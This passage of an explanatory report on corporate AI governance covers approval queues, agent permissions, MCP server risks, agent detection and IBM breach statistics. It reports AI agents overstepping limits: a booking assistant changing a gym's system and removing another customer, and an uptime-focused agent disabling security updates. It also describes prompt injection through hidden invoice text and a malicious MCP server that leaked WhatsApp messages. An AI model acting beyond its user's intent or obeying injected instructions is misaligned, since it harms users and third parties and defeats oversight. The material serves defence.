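A committee that meets monthly delays the average request by about two weeks, and one that meets quarterly delays it by about six weeks. The meeting schedule alone can't explain a six-month wait, but repeated rounds of questions or a queue of requests could explain it.

Suppose a committee receives 14 requests a month and can review 10 (FinCo's real numbers are unknown). The backlog grows by four a month, and because the committee takes requests in order, each new one waits for all the earlier ones.

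| Months since the committee started | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 1.2 months |
| 6 | 24 | 2.4 months |
| 12 | 48 | 4.8 months |
| 15 | 60 | 6 months |

A harmless request waits as long as a dangerous one. The committee may also seem to be working well, since it handles 10 requests every month and no single review is slow. If the company adds enough staff to review 14 a month, the queue stops growing, but the backlog stays at 48 requests, so a new request would still take more than three months.

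Now suppose that 60% of requests are low-risk and the company approves these in advance, for example by letting any team use the approved chatbot with public information. The committee then receives 5.6 requests a month and has room for 4.4 more. If the company also applies the rule to the backlog, it falls from 48 requests to about 19, which the committee can clear in four and a half months.

Pre-approval may let some risky projects go ahead without a full review. In this example, about 100 requests a year would skip the committee, so if staff wrongly classified 5% of them as low-risk, about five risky projects a year would avoid full review. Faster approvals may also attract people who previously didn't bother to ask. If total requests doubled to 28 a month, the committee would receive 11.2 a month, and the queue would start growing again. Some of those extra requests would still be good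 news for the company, because they would come from people who had been using AI without telling anyone.

### Minimum viable governance

Van der Meulen and colleagues recommend "minimum viable governance", the least governance that still manages risk effectively and lets the organisation take up new opportunities. They want companies to match the amount of review to the risk, and to change or abolish rules and committees that no longer help. Their main example is the three-tier review described earlier.

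They also recommend building controls into the tools. One healthcare organisation put its own software in front of its language models to log every interaction, check answers for hallucinations and filter out policy violations. With controls like these, staff can start work immediately and reviewers can step in when something goes wrong. FinCo could have done this with FinGPT, which already had several of the necessary safeguards.

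Companies should combine separate reviews into one process and involve risk staff early in projects. At another financial firm, a risk officer worked with the data platform team from the first day and attended its operations meetings. The team later passed a full audit with no findings. Finally, companies should account for the harm from delay by tracking how long decisions take as well as how many incidents occur.

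On this view, governance is too heavy when it slows innovation more than it reduces risk, and the warning signs are longer waits and growing unsanctioned use. It is too light when it exposes the company to unacceptable risk, as shown by more incidents or gaps in the records. These tests are hard to apply. A company can easily measure waiting times, but it can't see AI use on personal phones, and reported incidents may rise only because staff have become more willing to report them. If unsanctioned use and incidents rise together, the first suggests that the rules are too strict and the second that they are too loose, so the company has to work out which is true, or whether the rules are just badly designed.

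The evidence for the whole approach is thin, consisting mainly of one anonymous case, with shorter examples and quotations from executives at other organisations. The researchers also report that organisations with well-developed "minimum viable policy", an earlier and narrower version of the idea, halved the average time they needed for complex decisions. That result doesn't show whether fewer employees used unapproved tools. The faster decisions may also reflect better management, since well-run companies may be better at both writing short policies and deciding quickly.

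A large company could test whether pre-approval reduces unsanctioned use by introducing it in a randomly chosen half of its departments and comparing how often work devices in each half connect to personal AI accounts over the next six months. An anonymous survey could cover some of the use on phones. The company would also need to compare incidents in the two halves, since faster approval is little help if the newly approved projects cause more harm than the secret ones did.

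## What changes when the tool is an agent that acts on its own?

When a company approves a chatbot, it mainly decides what data employees may enter. An AI agent acts on its own, so the company also has to decide what the agent may change, which actions need a person's approval, and how to stop it.

An agent often works with the permissions of the employee who runs it. That employee may be able to delete a shared folder or email every customer, but would see at once that doing so was absurd. An agent may do it because it misread an instruction or found a shortcut. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cybersecurity agencies from five countries, gives the example of an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible. It might turn off security updates because they require restarts.

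In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported a small case of an AI agent acting on its own. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), a customer's AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. The user had not explicitly approved this. The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised people to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to review and approve the agents' actions.

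The user could have followed that advice, but the gym had no control over the assistant. The gym's only protection was its booking system, which accepted both changes. Companies need to enforce their rules in their own software because customers' agents will use it too.

The six agencies give organisations similar advice, and suggest first considering whether a repetitive task could be simplified or dropped instead of automated.

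### An agent that pays suppliers

The agencies describe a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. The company checks these permissions only once, when it introduces the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. Nobody notices for some time because the attacker's actions look like the trusted agent's usual work in the logs.

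Suppose the insurance company wants a similar agent for the 600 supplier invoices it receives each month. The agent would read each invoice, find the matching order and prepare the payment. The insurer could set its permissions like this:

| System | What the agent may do alone | What a person must approve | What the agent can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Read the invoices mailbox and draft replies | Sending a reply | Open any other mailbox |
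| Files | Read supplier contracts and orders | Saving a correction to an order | Open claims or staff files, or change a contract |
| Payments | Prepare payments to suppliers already on file | Releasing a payment | Add a supplier, change bank details or raise its own limits |
| Logs | Nothing, because the other systems write them | Deleting an entry | Edit or delete entries |

The email, file and payment systems have to enforce these limits. An instruction to the agent is not enough, because a prompt injection could override it. If a fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to pay a new account, the agent may try, but the payment system will block it because the agent doesn't have permission to change bank details.

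The agent should also have its own login, known as a non-human identity, instead of using an accounts clerk's. The insurer can then give it fewer permissions than the clerk has, tell their actions apart in the logs, and shut the agent out without locking out the clerk. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when a job is finished and a new permission check at every request.

A separate login creates a new problem if other employees can give the agent instructions. A marketer who isn't allowed to read supplier contracts could ask the agent to summarise one. Security specialists call a trusted program used in this way a "confused deputy". To prevent this, the insurer has to check the permissions of both the agent and the person asking.

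At first, a person would approve every payment. At two minutes each, 600 approvals a month would take 20 hours. The approver should see the original invoice, the order and the bank account on file, because the agent's summary would repeat any mistake it had made. The agencies also say that the people who design or run the system should decide which actions need approval, and never leave that to the agent.

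After a few months without serious errors, the insurer might let the agent release payments under £500 that match an order exactly. If 450 of the 600 invoices qualify, approving the other 150 would take only five hours a month. Capping the agent's payments at £5,000 a day in total would limit the loss from a fault that goes unnoticed for five working days to at most £25,000. The agencies support increasing an agent's independence in stages, but would probably still object to this step unless the insurer could show that small, capped payments were low-risk.

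The logs should record which emails and files the agent opened, which tools it used, what it prepared and who approved it. Even then, investigators may struggle to reconstruct a mistake. An agent can act differently when given the same instruction twice, and its logs can be so long and repetitive that the important entry is hard to find.

Finally, the insurer needs a way to stop the agent. In a July notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended live monitoring, alerts and a mechanism to interrupt an agent. The insurer could give the accounts team a pause button, let IT cancel the agent's login, and have the payment system hold everything the agent has prepared. These measures don't recover money that has already left the bank, so delaying each payment by a few hours would help. They also don't stop any separate program that the agent has created.

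### Connections that change after approval

The invoice agent needs a way to reach the three systems. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data, which Anthropic published in November 2024. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot support it, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent tools, such as file search or messaging. Anyone can write one, so even a well-known vendor's agent may depend on a server written by an unknown developer.

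MCP leaves most security decisions to the people who write these programs. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) points out that checking who may use a server is optional, and that many servers keep few logs or none. Permissions can also be far too broad. Users of the server for GitHub, a site where developers store code, gave the tools blanket access to act for them, so a malicious tool could read a company's private code and publish it.

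The hardest problem for a purchasing review is that a server can change after the company has approved it. Its author can add a capability or extend its access, often without further approval. Researchers demonstrated the danger with a malicious server that had a harmless description at installation and different instructions later. It caused an agent to reveal WhatsApp messages that the agent could reach through another, trusted server.

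The insurer should therefore approve a specific version of each server, run its own copy where possible, and review any update before installing it. The NSA also recommends keeping an inventory of MCP agents and tools with their versions, and regularly scanning the company network for unauthorised servers, though a scan can miss a server that runs entirely inside one laptop.

These reviews matter more as agents go beyond looking things up. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of about 177,000 MCP tools, in which tools that change something, such as a file or a booking, rose from 27% to 65% of usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

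### When tools multiply

An agent can also write new tools. If an accounts clerk asks a coding agent to sort invoice attachments, the agent might write a script and schedule it to run every night. The script may keep running long after the clerk has forgotten it. Nobody bought it, so it never went through a purchasing review. Canale and Soulis cite a McKinsey survey in which almost one in three people said their company had decided not to buy some software because coding agents could produce it in-house.

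They argue that unapproved tools could multiply because agents make tools almost free to create, act without asking IT, and sometimes build tools that themselves contain agents. Their model begins with ordinary shadow IT. Suppose 1,000 employees together adopt 50 unapproved tools a month, and 5% of existing tools disappear each month because IT removes them or people stop using them. The number of unapproved tools levels off at 1,000, because 5% of 1,000 is 50, the same number that employees add each month.

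With agents, some of the tools produce more tools:

Tools next month = (1 − *δ* + *σφ*) × tools this month + *ρ* × agent users

Here *δ* is the share of tools that disappear each month, *φ* is the share of tools that contain an agent, *σ* is the number of new tools that each tool with an agent creates per month, and *ρ* is the number that each employee with an agent creates per month. Each existing tool therefore creates an average of *σφ* new tools per month. If *σφ* is larger than *δ*, the number of tools grows exponentially, even if no more employees start using agents.

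The table assumes that all 1,000 employees use agents and that each creates one tool every two months (*ρ* = 0.5). The last two rows use values that Canale and Soulis chose for illustration.

| Tools that disappear each month (*δ*) | New tools per existing tool each month (*σφ*) | Number of unapproved tools |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | Levels off at 10,000 |
| 5% | 0.04 | Levels off at 50,000 |
| 5% | 0.10 | Grows without limit, eventually by about 5% a month |
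| 15% | 0.10 | Levels off at 10,000 |

In the last row, the company stops the exponential growth by tripling the rate at which tools disappear, but it still ends up with 10,000 tools, up from 1,000 before agents. To get back to 1,000, it would also have to reduce the number that people and agents create, for example by offering approved tools or giving agents fewer permissions.

Canale and Soulis don't claim that any company is above the threshold. Nobody has measured *σ*, and the model is built to produce exponential growth above the threshold. In reality, employees would run out of useful tasks or the company would run out of money for computing. The closest evidence is in *Hunt Them All*, in which Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro examined more than 19,000 public MCP server projects and found signs of AI involvement in at least 20%. This suggests that AI helps build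 tools for agents, but a person may have requested every one of them.

The model also gives every tool equal weight. A script that renames attachments matters much less than one that can pay suppliers, so a company might reasonably tolerate thousands of renaming scripts but search hard for any that can make payments.

### Telling an agent from an ordinary program

IT has to find an agent before it can decide to remove it. A list of installed software will include well-known agents, but not a short script an employee wrote. IT can also look for programs that behave like agents, for example by staying connected to an outside service while running commands on the laptop, but many ordinary programs do this too.

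Canale and Soulis describe the problem with what they call a "behavioural twin". One script contacts an AI model every few seconds and runs a command after each reply. A second script differs only in the address it contacts, which is that of a public library of software packages. The second script isn't an agent, but it starts the same processes and makes connections at the same times. A detector that uses only this behaviour must either flag both scripts or miss both.

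The software Agent Detector reports a probable agent when a program is connected to a known AI service and is also running commands. It relies on a list of 39 tools and 184 entries for AI services, which somebody has to keep up to date.

They tested it on one Windows laptop with 24 small programs:

- Twelve were synthetic agents, which contacted AI services or stand-ins for them and mostly ran harmless commands. They used invalid keys, so no real model answered.
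- Three were AI components that are not agents by themselves, such as an MCP server running alone.
- Nine were harmless workloads. Three of these were behavioural twins, five were ordinary developer tasks such as downloading and building software, and one was a script that had inherited a setting related to AI.

Each program ran for about half a minute, during which Agent Detector scanned the laptop three times. Canale and Soulis repeated the whole test five times with an ordinary user's permissions and five times with an administrator's. They compared Agent Detector with a search for known program names and with two rules based on behaviour. The table gives the majority result of the five runs with ordinary permissions.

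| Method | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) | AI components found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour of scripting programs | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Behaviour of any program | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Both behaviour rules flagged all three synthetic agents and an ordinary software installation. On the same laptop, the broader rule also flagged a popular code editor and Windows Explorer, the program that displays folders. The search for known names missed the agents because they had no product names.

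Agent Detector is probably less reliable than its perfect score suggests. It found two of the twelve agents in only three of the five runs. With administrator permissions it found eleven, a difference Canale and Soulis attribute to timing. They had also corrected the software after earlier versions failed on some of the same programs, so results on those programs don't show how well it handles new ones. Even if the twelve agents were a random sample of real ones, the 95% confidence interval for the share it finds would run from 74% to 100%.

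The larger limitation is that the test scans began seconds after each agent started, while in normal use the software scans once an hour. When Canale and Soulis scanned at 40 random moments for an agent that worked intermittently, they detected it 15 times. The software can also miss agents that run only briefly or whose AI service it doesn't recognise. The test supports the argument that behaviour alone is not enough, but it can't show what share of agents the software would find across a real company. Canale and Soulis propose a trial on employees' laptops to measure that.

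### Half of developers, but no shadow agents

Evidence on how common these agents are seems to conflict. In Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026), 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. But none of the Australian infrastructure leaders whom Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed knew of any unapproved agents. One said of agent platforms, "we're not seeing any of that at all".

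Both can be true, partly because the figures cover different people. Snyk, a security company, scanned the computers of software developers, including early adopters of one of its own products. A water company with 1,000 employees might have 20 developers. If half of them had an MCP server on their laptops, that would be ten people, or 1% of the workforce, and a senior manager could easily be unaware of the servers.

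Snyk's figure doesn't measure shadow AI, because it also includes servers that IT approved, and an installed server doesn't prove that anyone uses an agent. Snyk reported a security problem in the setup of one in seven developers who had MCP servers, or about 7% of all the developers it scanned. The scan identified weaknesses but didn't show how many led to harm.

The Australian leaders could report only what they knew. Some described administrators who "can install anything" and developers who tried models before asking for approval. Their answers are good evidence that unapproved agents had not become a visible problem by early 2026, but weak evidence that none existed.

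It is also possible that many of the operators really had none. Another Snyk study, of companies' software projects, found an MCP server or an agent-building framework in 1,004 of 3,044 customer accounts (33%), according to Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026). It found neither in the rest, although it covered only what Snyk could detect in code and related data.

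When it announced that study, Snyk (2026) said that most security teams see only about a third of their organisation's AI. Snyk attributes this to teams listing their AI models but leaving out the databases, frameworks and other components around them. Canale and Soulis cite the figure as evidence that most unapproved tools go unnoticed, but a team could miss two-thirds of its components in this way and still know about every agent. Snyk also has a commercial interest in the gap, since it sells a product that it says finds the agents and MCP servers on developers' machines and controls what the agents do.

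### Registers and identities for agents

A register of agents is an AI inventory with more detail. For the invoice agent, it would list the responsible employee, the login, the permissions, the MCP servers with their versions, and the approval's expiry date. The six agencies recommend regularly comparing the register with the agents that are actually running. Suppose the insurer has 40 agents on its register and a scan finds 46, of which 37 match. IT then has nine unregistered agents to investigate. The scan also missed three registered agents, which may have been idle or may no longer be needed.

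Some products now help with the scan. Microsoft's documentation, as Canale and Soulis quote it, describes a feature of its Defender security software that recognises an agent when its process runs. Defender counts each combination of user, device and type of agent separately, so the same agent on two laptops appears twice. Administrators see the results under the heading "shadow AI" in a preview version of the Microsoft 365 admin centre. The feature covers a list of named agents, including Claude Desktop and ChatGPT's desktop app, but not scripts that employees write. When Canale and Soulis wrote, it could block only one of the listed agents.

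The NSA suggests using the MCP Registry, a catalogue service from the protocol's developers, to register approved MCP servers and offer them to staff. This makes reviewed servers easy for employees to find, but doesn't stop them from installing others.

In *AI Trust OS*, Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026) propose that companies stop relying on people to register their own systems and instead use software that reads the monitoring data AI applications already produce and automatically adds any undocumented system to the inventory. This could work well for applications that engineering teams build and monitor, but it would miss a clerk's nightly script, which probably sends no monitoring data.

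A register offers more protection if the company's systems check it. The agencies advise refusing access to any agent or key that is not on it. The insurer's payment system would then reject an unregistered agent, even if IT had never found it. But this works only if the agent has its own identity. If an employee's agent uses the employee's login, the payment system treats it as the employee. For the most sensitive actions, the insurer can require a confirmation that the agent can't give, such as a fingerprint or a code from a separate device.

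## Do companies with stronger controls suffer less harm?

Companies with stronger AI controls may well suffer less harm, but the most widely quoted evidence can't show whether they do. It comes from an annual study of data breaches published by IBM, which sells security software. Every organisation in the study has had a breach, so the study can't compare them with organisations that avoided one. It also leaves out harms other than breaches, such as unfair decisions.

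### What IBM found in 2025 and 2026

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried out 3,558 interviews at 602 organisations in 16 countries and regions for the 2026 edition, according to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026). All the organisations had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM sponsored the research and analysed and published the results.

IBM (2026) announced in July that the average breach cost $4.99 million. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) wrongly puts the average at $6 million and gives $4.99 million as the previous year's figure. The $6 million is the average for attacks in which criminals used AI, for example to imitate an executive's voice. A company's rules on its employees' AI tools do little to prevent such attacks.

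The table compares the 2026 results with those in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), which covered 600 organisations.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Had an AI policy in place | 37% | 32% |
| Were still developing one | 22% | 33% |
| Had no policy | 41% | 35% |
| Had a strict approval process for AI deployments | 45% of those with a policy | 38% |
| Audited regularly for unsanctioned AI | 34% of those with a policy | 29% |
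| Trained employees on AI risks | 36% of those with a policy | 30% |
| Had a security incident involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% |
| Average cost of a breach | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
| Average cost of a breach involving shadow AI | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |

From one Ponemon survey to the next, fewer organisations had finished policies and more had shadow AI incidents. Weaker governance may have caused the increase in incidents, but Ponemon recruits different organisations each year, and employees' use of AI grew quickly over the same period. In Verizon's data, the share of employees who regularly used AI on work devices tripled in a year.

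A shadow AI incident may also be separate from the breach that brought an organisation into the study. IBM (2025) announced that one in five organisations had "a breach due to shadow AI", but the question in the report was whether they had experienced "a security incident involving shadow AI". In 2026, 49% of these incidents led to lost or compromised data, so about 21% of the organisations (0.43 × 0.49) had a shadow AI incident that affected data, half the headline figure of 43%.

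Controls on AI agents were also patchy. Only 46% of organisations secured the non-human identities in their AI workflows, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Of those, 36% monitored how the identities behaved, which is about 17% of all organisations. Without this monitoring, an organisation may not notice when an attacker takes over an agent's login.

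### How many organisations require approval?

The 2025 report gives its figures for approvals, audits and training as shares of the organisations that had an AI policy, which were 37% of the sample. Of those, 45% had strict approval processes, or about 17% of the whole sample (0.37 × 0.45), and 34% audited for unsanctioned AI, or about 13% of the whole sample.

The 2026 shares may not all use the same base. Security Management and Emerging Europe both present the 38% as a share of all the organisations. If it is instead a share of the 32% with a policy, only about 12% of the sample had both a policy and a strict approval process, and about 9% had a policy and regular audits.

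The base also determines whether approvals became rarer. If it stayed the same, approvals fell from 45% to 38% of that base, and from 17% to 12% of the whole sample. If IBM switched to counting all the organisations, the 45% and 38% aren't comparable, and approvals may have become more common, rising from 17% to 38% of the whole sample. That rise assumes that organisations without a finished policy had no approval process in 2025, which may be wrong, because a company can require approval before it has written a full policy.

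The 2025 report is inconsistent elsewhere too. It says that 63% of organisations had no AI governance policies, but later says that 87% had no policies or processes to mitigate AI risk. Both figures support the claim that AI governance was uncommon among breached organisations, but the 24-point gap between them makes small year-to-year changes hard to trust.

### What the 92% figure proves

Among organisations that had a breach of an AI model or application, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI. Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs* (2026) treats this as proof that poor governance drives the cost of breaches. By itself, the figure shows only that such controls were rare among these organisations. If 92% of all organisations also lacked them, the figure would be little evidence that weak controls lead to harm.

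There is a partial comparison. Across all the breached organisations, only 40% reported using access controls on AI models and data, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). About 60% therefore did not. About 21% of the sample had an AI breach, so the published percentages imply roughly these numbers:

| | AI breach | Other breach only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
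| Had AI access controls | 10 | 231 | 241 |
| Lacked them | 116 | 245 | 361 |
| Total | 126 | 476 | 602 |

On these numbers, 4% of organisations with controls had an AI breach, compared with 32% of those without. There are three reasons not to read this difference as an eightfold reduction in risk.

People may judge their controls differently after a breach. Someone at a company where an attacker has just got in through an AI system is unlikely to call its access controls "proper", while someone with identical controls and no AI breach might. If the true share without controls was 60% in both groups, about 76 of the 126 organisations would have lacked them. The reported share would reach 92% if just 40 interviewees from the remaining organisations marked down their controls in hindsight.

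Organisations with AI access controls probably differ from those without them in other ways. They may have more security staff, install updates faster or connect fewer systems to their AI. Any of these could prevent breaches, which would make the access controls look more effective than they are.

Leaving out organisations without a breach can create an apparent difference where none exists. Suppose 1,000 companies have AI access controls and 1,000 don't, and 20 in each group have an AI breach, so the controls achieve nothing. Suppose also that the companies with controls are larger and hold more data, so another 180 of them have some other kind of breach, compared with 60 of those without controls. A study of only breached companies would find AI breaches at 20 of 200 companies with controls (10%) and 20 of 80 without (25%), so the controls would appear to cut the risk by more than half.

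This last problem can't explain the whole difference in IBM's data, because that would require companies with controls to have other breaches at about 11 times the rate of companies without them. Some of the difference may therefore be real protection, but we can't tell from the study how much.

The causes of the AI breaches are a better argument for access controls than the statistics on breached companies. The most common causes were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). In either case, an attacker can steal less if the AI system can open only a few files.

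### Why the cost figures don't measure savings

Security teams use the report to justify their budgets, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), which itself treats differences in average cost as money saved. For shadow AI, the usual comparison is between $5.39 million and the overall average of $4.99 million. This understates the gap because the overall average includes the shadow AI cases. If those were 43% of breaches, the others must have averaged about $4.69 million:

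(4.99 − 0.43 × 5.39) ÷ 0.57 ≈ 4.69

The gap of $0.70 million could still come from a modest difference in where the organisations are based, and not from shadow AI. Breaches in the United States cost $11.5 million on average. If American organisations made up 11% of the sample, as in 2025, the rest averaged about $4.2 million. If, hypothetically, American organisations were 16.5% of those with shadow AI incidents and 7% of those without, this would produce the entire gap even if shadow AI added nothing to the cost of any breach.

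In the 2025 edition, IBM also estimates that breaches cost about $147,000 less on average at organisations with AI governance policies, and about $192,000 less at those with either AI governance technology or employee training. IBM analysed 30 such factors, each "in isolation", so an organisation with several good controls can contribute to several of the apparent savings. The 21 factors associated with lower costs add up to $3.77 million, or 85% of the average cost of a breach, but a company can't expect to save that much by adopting all of them.

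Average cost per breach is also the wrong measure for a control that prevents breaches. Suppose a group of companies would have eight breaches costing $1 million each and two costing $10 million each, for an average of $2.8 million. A new control prevents all eight of the smaller ones. Total losses fall from $28 million to $20 million, but the average rises to $10 million, so a study of only breached companies would make the control appear to more than triple the cost of a breach.

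The dollar amounts are estimates. In the 2025 study, interviewees marked costs on a number line instead of supplying figures from their accounts, and estimated indirect costs separately. The researchers also had to estimate the value of lost customers. They excluded very small and very large breaches, so the results cover only those of between 2,960 and 113,620 records.

IBM acknowledges that its sample isn't random, so margins of error can't be calculated. The researchers believe the sample favours organisations with mature privacy or security programmes, and they did not test whether organisations that declined to take part differed from those that did. If organisations with mature programmes are more likely to have AI policies, the 32% may overstate how common such policies are among all breached organisations.

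IBM also sells products for identity management, encryption and security automation, all of which its study associates with cheaper breaches. IBM discloses many of the study's weaknesses, but a company considering one of these products should not assume that buying it would cut breach costs by the difference the study found.

### Why another survey found policies at 91% of companies

ManageEngine's *The Shadow AI Surge in Enterprises* reports that 91% of organisations had AI policies, compared with IBM's figure of 32%. ManageEngine sells IT management software, and the polling company Censuswide ran the survey for it in May 2025. Censuswide surveyed 350 IT decision-makers and 350 other employees in the United States and Canada, all at companies with at least 500 staff and more than $10 million in annual revenue.

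Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counts as a policy. IBM separates finished policies from those in development, and 65% of its 2026 sample had one or the other. ManageEngine's 91% may include drafts or a few lines in the staff handbook, and only 55% in that study claimed to have clear, enforced guidelines. IBM also describes the policies it counts as ones for managing AI or detecting shadow AI, a stricter standard than having rules on what employees may do.

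The respondents also differ. Large North American companies are more likely than the wider range of organisations in IBM's study to have staff who write policies. IT managers may speak well of rules they are responsible for, while IBM's interviewees had recently dealt with a breach and had reason to notice what was missing.

The insurance company from earlier sections might have a one-page rule against pasting customer data into chatbots but still be working out how to detect unapproved tools. It could then truthfully tell ManageEngine that it had a policy and IBM that its policy was in development.

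The two surveys together also can't show that policies prevent breaches. ManageEngine's survey did not select companies based on whether they had avoided a breach, so its respondents aren't an unbreached comparison group. Having a policy didn't eliminate shadow AI, since 70% of the IT decision-makers had found unauthorised AI use in their organisations. There might have been even more without the policies, but the survey can't test this.

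### A study that would answer the question

The cheapest way to improve the study would be for Ponemon to also interview organisations with no known breach. It already matches each year's sample to earlier ones by industry, size and location, so it could match the unbreached group the same way. If, say, 60% of breached organisations lacked a control, compared with 40% of similar unbreached ones, that would be some evidence that the control helps. Knowing about a breach could still affect how interviewees judge their controls, so the researchers should also check settings and records from before the breach.

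Insurers' claims data could avoid this problem. An insurer that sells cover against cyberattacks can record an applicant's controls before anything goes wrong, and it has customers who never make a claim. Researchers could follow several thousand insured companies for two years and compare claims among those of similar size, industry and AI use. Claims would miss losses too small to be worth reporting, and applicants may exaggerate their controls to get a lower price, so the insurer would need to verify a sample of the answers.

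Even then, careful companies might have fewer breaches for reasons that nobody recorded. To rule this out, the insurer could offer free help with AI access controls to a randomly chosen half of its customers. Suppose 2% of companies normally have an AI breach each year and the controls cut that to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a one-year trial would need about 2,300 companies in each group. The total of 4,600 is nearly eight times IBM's sample. If only half of the companies offered help accepted it, the rate in that group would fall to 1.5%, and the trial would need about 10,800 companies per group.

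The researchers would also have to count breaches the same way in both groups. Access controls usually come with better logs, so the companies that received help would discover incidents that the others missed, and the controls could appear to cause breaches. The main measure should therefore be harm that can be discovered without the company's own monitoring, such as fraud against its customers or its data appearing for sale.

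## Does corporate IT control amount to AI safety governance?

Corporate IT control amounts to AI safety governance for some harms. AI safety governance means the rules, checks and powers that keep AI systems from seriously harming people, including people who have no dealings with the company using the system. IT departments are well placed to prevent leaks and break-ins, which hurt the company as well as its customers. They are much worse placed to prevent wrong or unfair decisions about customers and job applicants, and they can do almost nothing about a criminal who uses a very capable model outside the company.

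### Why it could count as safety governance

A model can't harm customers until somebody uses it, and inside a company, IT usually controls the last step before use. For example, an insurer's IT department can let a tool summarize complaints but refuse to connect it to the payment system. A model developer with thousands of business customers doesn't know how each one plans to use the model and couldn't make that decision separately for each of them.

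Limits on data and permissions work even when nobody understands the model. For example, a tool with no access to a company's claims database can't leak its contents, whatever has gone wrong with the tool.

If something goes wrong, IT can check which files an approved tool opened and cut off its access within minutes. A developer can also withdraw a model, but this would interrupt work at every customer, so the developer will probably wait for stronger evidence. An insurer's IT staff, for example, can stop one tool in one department on a suspicion.

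### Why it may only protect the company

The IT department works for the company, and some AI errors save the company money. Suppose the refund tool wrongly refuses £40 to 2% of the 400 customers who complain each week. That is eight customers a week, and the insurer keeps about £16,600 a year. IT staff who would work through the night to stop a leak of those complaints may never look for the refund errors. This needn't be cynicism, because customers who don't know that the insurer owed them £40 don't challenge the refusal, so nobody opens an incident.

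IT reviews also tend to judge how a vendor protects data, which is weak evidence of how its model behaves. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed Australian infrastructure managers, some of whom trusted large AI companies to handle data properly, calling them "big trusted vendors" or firms with too much reputation to lose. That trust may be justified for data, but one participant complained that vendors "change the model whenever they want" and don't disclose which model is running. Even with a trustworthy vendor, a customer may therefore be unable to tell whether earlier test results still apply.

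Finally, IT answers to executives, who often want staff to use more AI. At one Australian operator, the known incidents had not seemed serious enough to justify drastic measures. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues warn that each harmless breach makes the next one seem more acceptable. A company can reasonably relax after harmless breaches only if it would notice a harmful one.

Companies don't always give in to pressure to adopt AI. At FinCo, cautious reviewers nearly stopped innovation, but mainly because they were concerned about risks to the firm itself. Strict IT control can therefore serve mostly to protect the company.

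### Harm by harm

A department can prevent a harm only if it wants to, finds out about the harm, knows what to do and has the power to do it. The table applies these four tests to a typical large company. The entries are judgements, since nobody has measured most of them. Breach statistics can't provide the missing measurements because they cover only companies that had a breach.

| Harm | Motive | Information | Skill | Power |
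|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaks | Strong for customer data, weaker for data whose loss mainly hurts others | Good on company accounts and laptops, almost none on personal phones | High, because IT has done this work for decades | High over permissions, low once a vendor holds the data |
| Compromised systems | Strong, because an attack can stop the business | Good inside the company, poor inside the vendor | High for ordinary attacks, lower for prompt injection | High on the company's network, but only the vendor can repair its product |
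| False output that someone relies on | Strong if the company pays for the error, weak if a customer does | Poor, because logs record answers but not whether they are true | Low, because judging answers takes knowledge of the subject | Moderate. IT can demand a pilot or remove a tool, but can't make people check |
| Discrimination against applicants or customers | Weak, unless the law or bad publicity makes it expensive | Poor, because it appears only in totals for each group | Low, because it takes statistical and legal knowledge | Moderate. IT can block a use it knows about, but other departments make the decisions |
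| Misuse by staff | Strong if staff cheat the company, weak if managers order the misuse | Good in approved accounts, poor elsewhere | Moderate. IT can spot a stolen list more easily than a misleading letter | High over accounts, low over managers |
| An agent acting against its user's intent | Strong, because the damage often starts in the company's own systems | Moderate, if other systems record what the agent does | Moderate for permissions, low for predicting behaviour | High, if the agent has its own login and narrow permissions |
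| Large-scale harm from very capable models | Weak, because most of the cost falls on others | Very poor, because IT can't see what other users do | Very low | Almost none outside the company's own network |

A company's selfish motives hardly matter when it is guarding against leaks and break-ins. If the insurer secures its claims database to avoid bad publicity, customers who want their illnesses kept private are protected as well as if it had acted out of kindness. The protection weakens where the company's interests differ from other people's, as with the Australian operators that worried less about leaked technical documents than about customer data.

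False output is harder for IT to control because IT can record every answer a tool gives without knowing which ones are wrong. In the Australian interviews, participants doubted that staff fully reviewed what the tools produced, and one described people accepting an answer because "that's what Copilot or ChatGPT said". The complaints team could catch many of these errors, since it knows what a good summary contains. IT can make such checks a condition of approval, but it has to rely on other staff to do them.

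People who check every decision can still miss discrimination. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs at the insurer, and a manager's AI tool recommends interviews for 20% of the men and 14% of the women. All 170 recommended candidates may be well qualified, so no single recommendation looks wrong. The gap appears only when somebody compares the totals for men and women, which IT can't do from its logs because they don't record applicants' sex.

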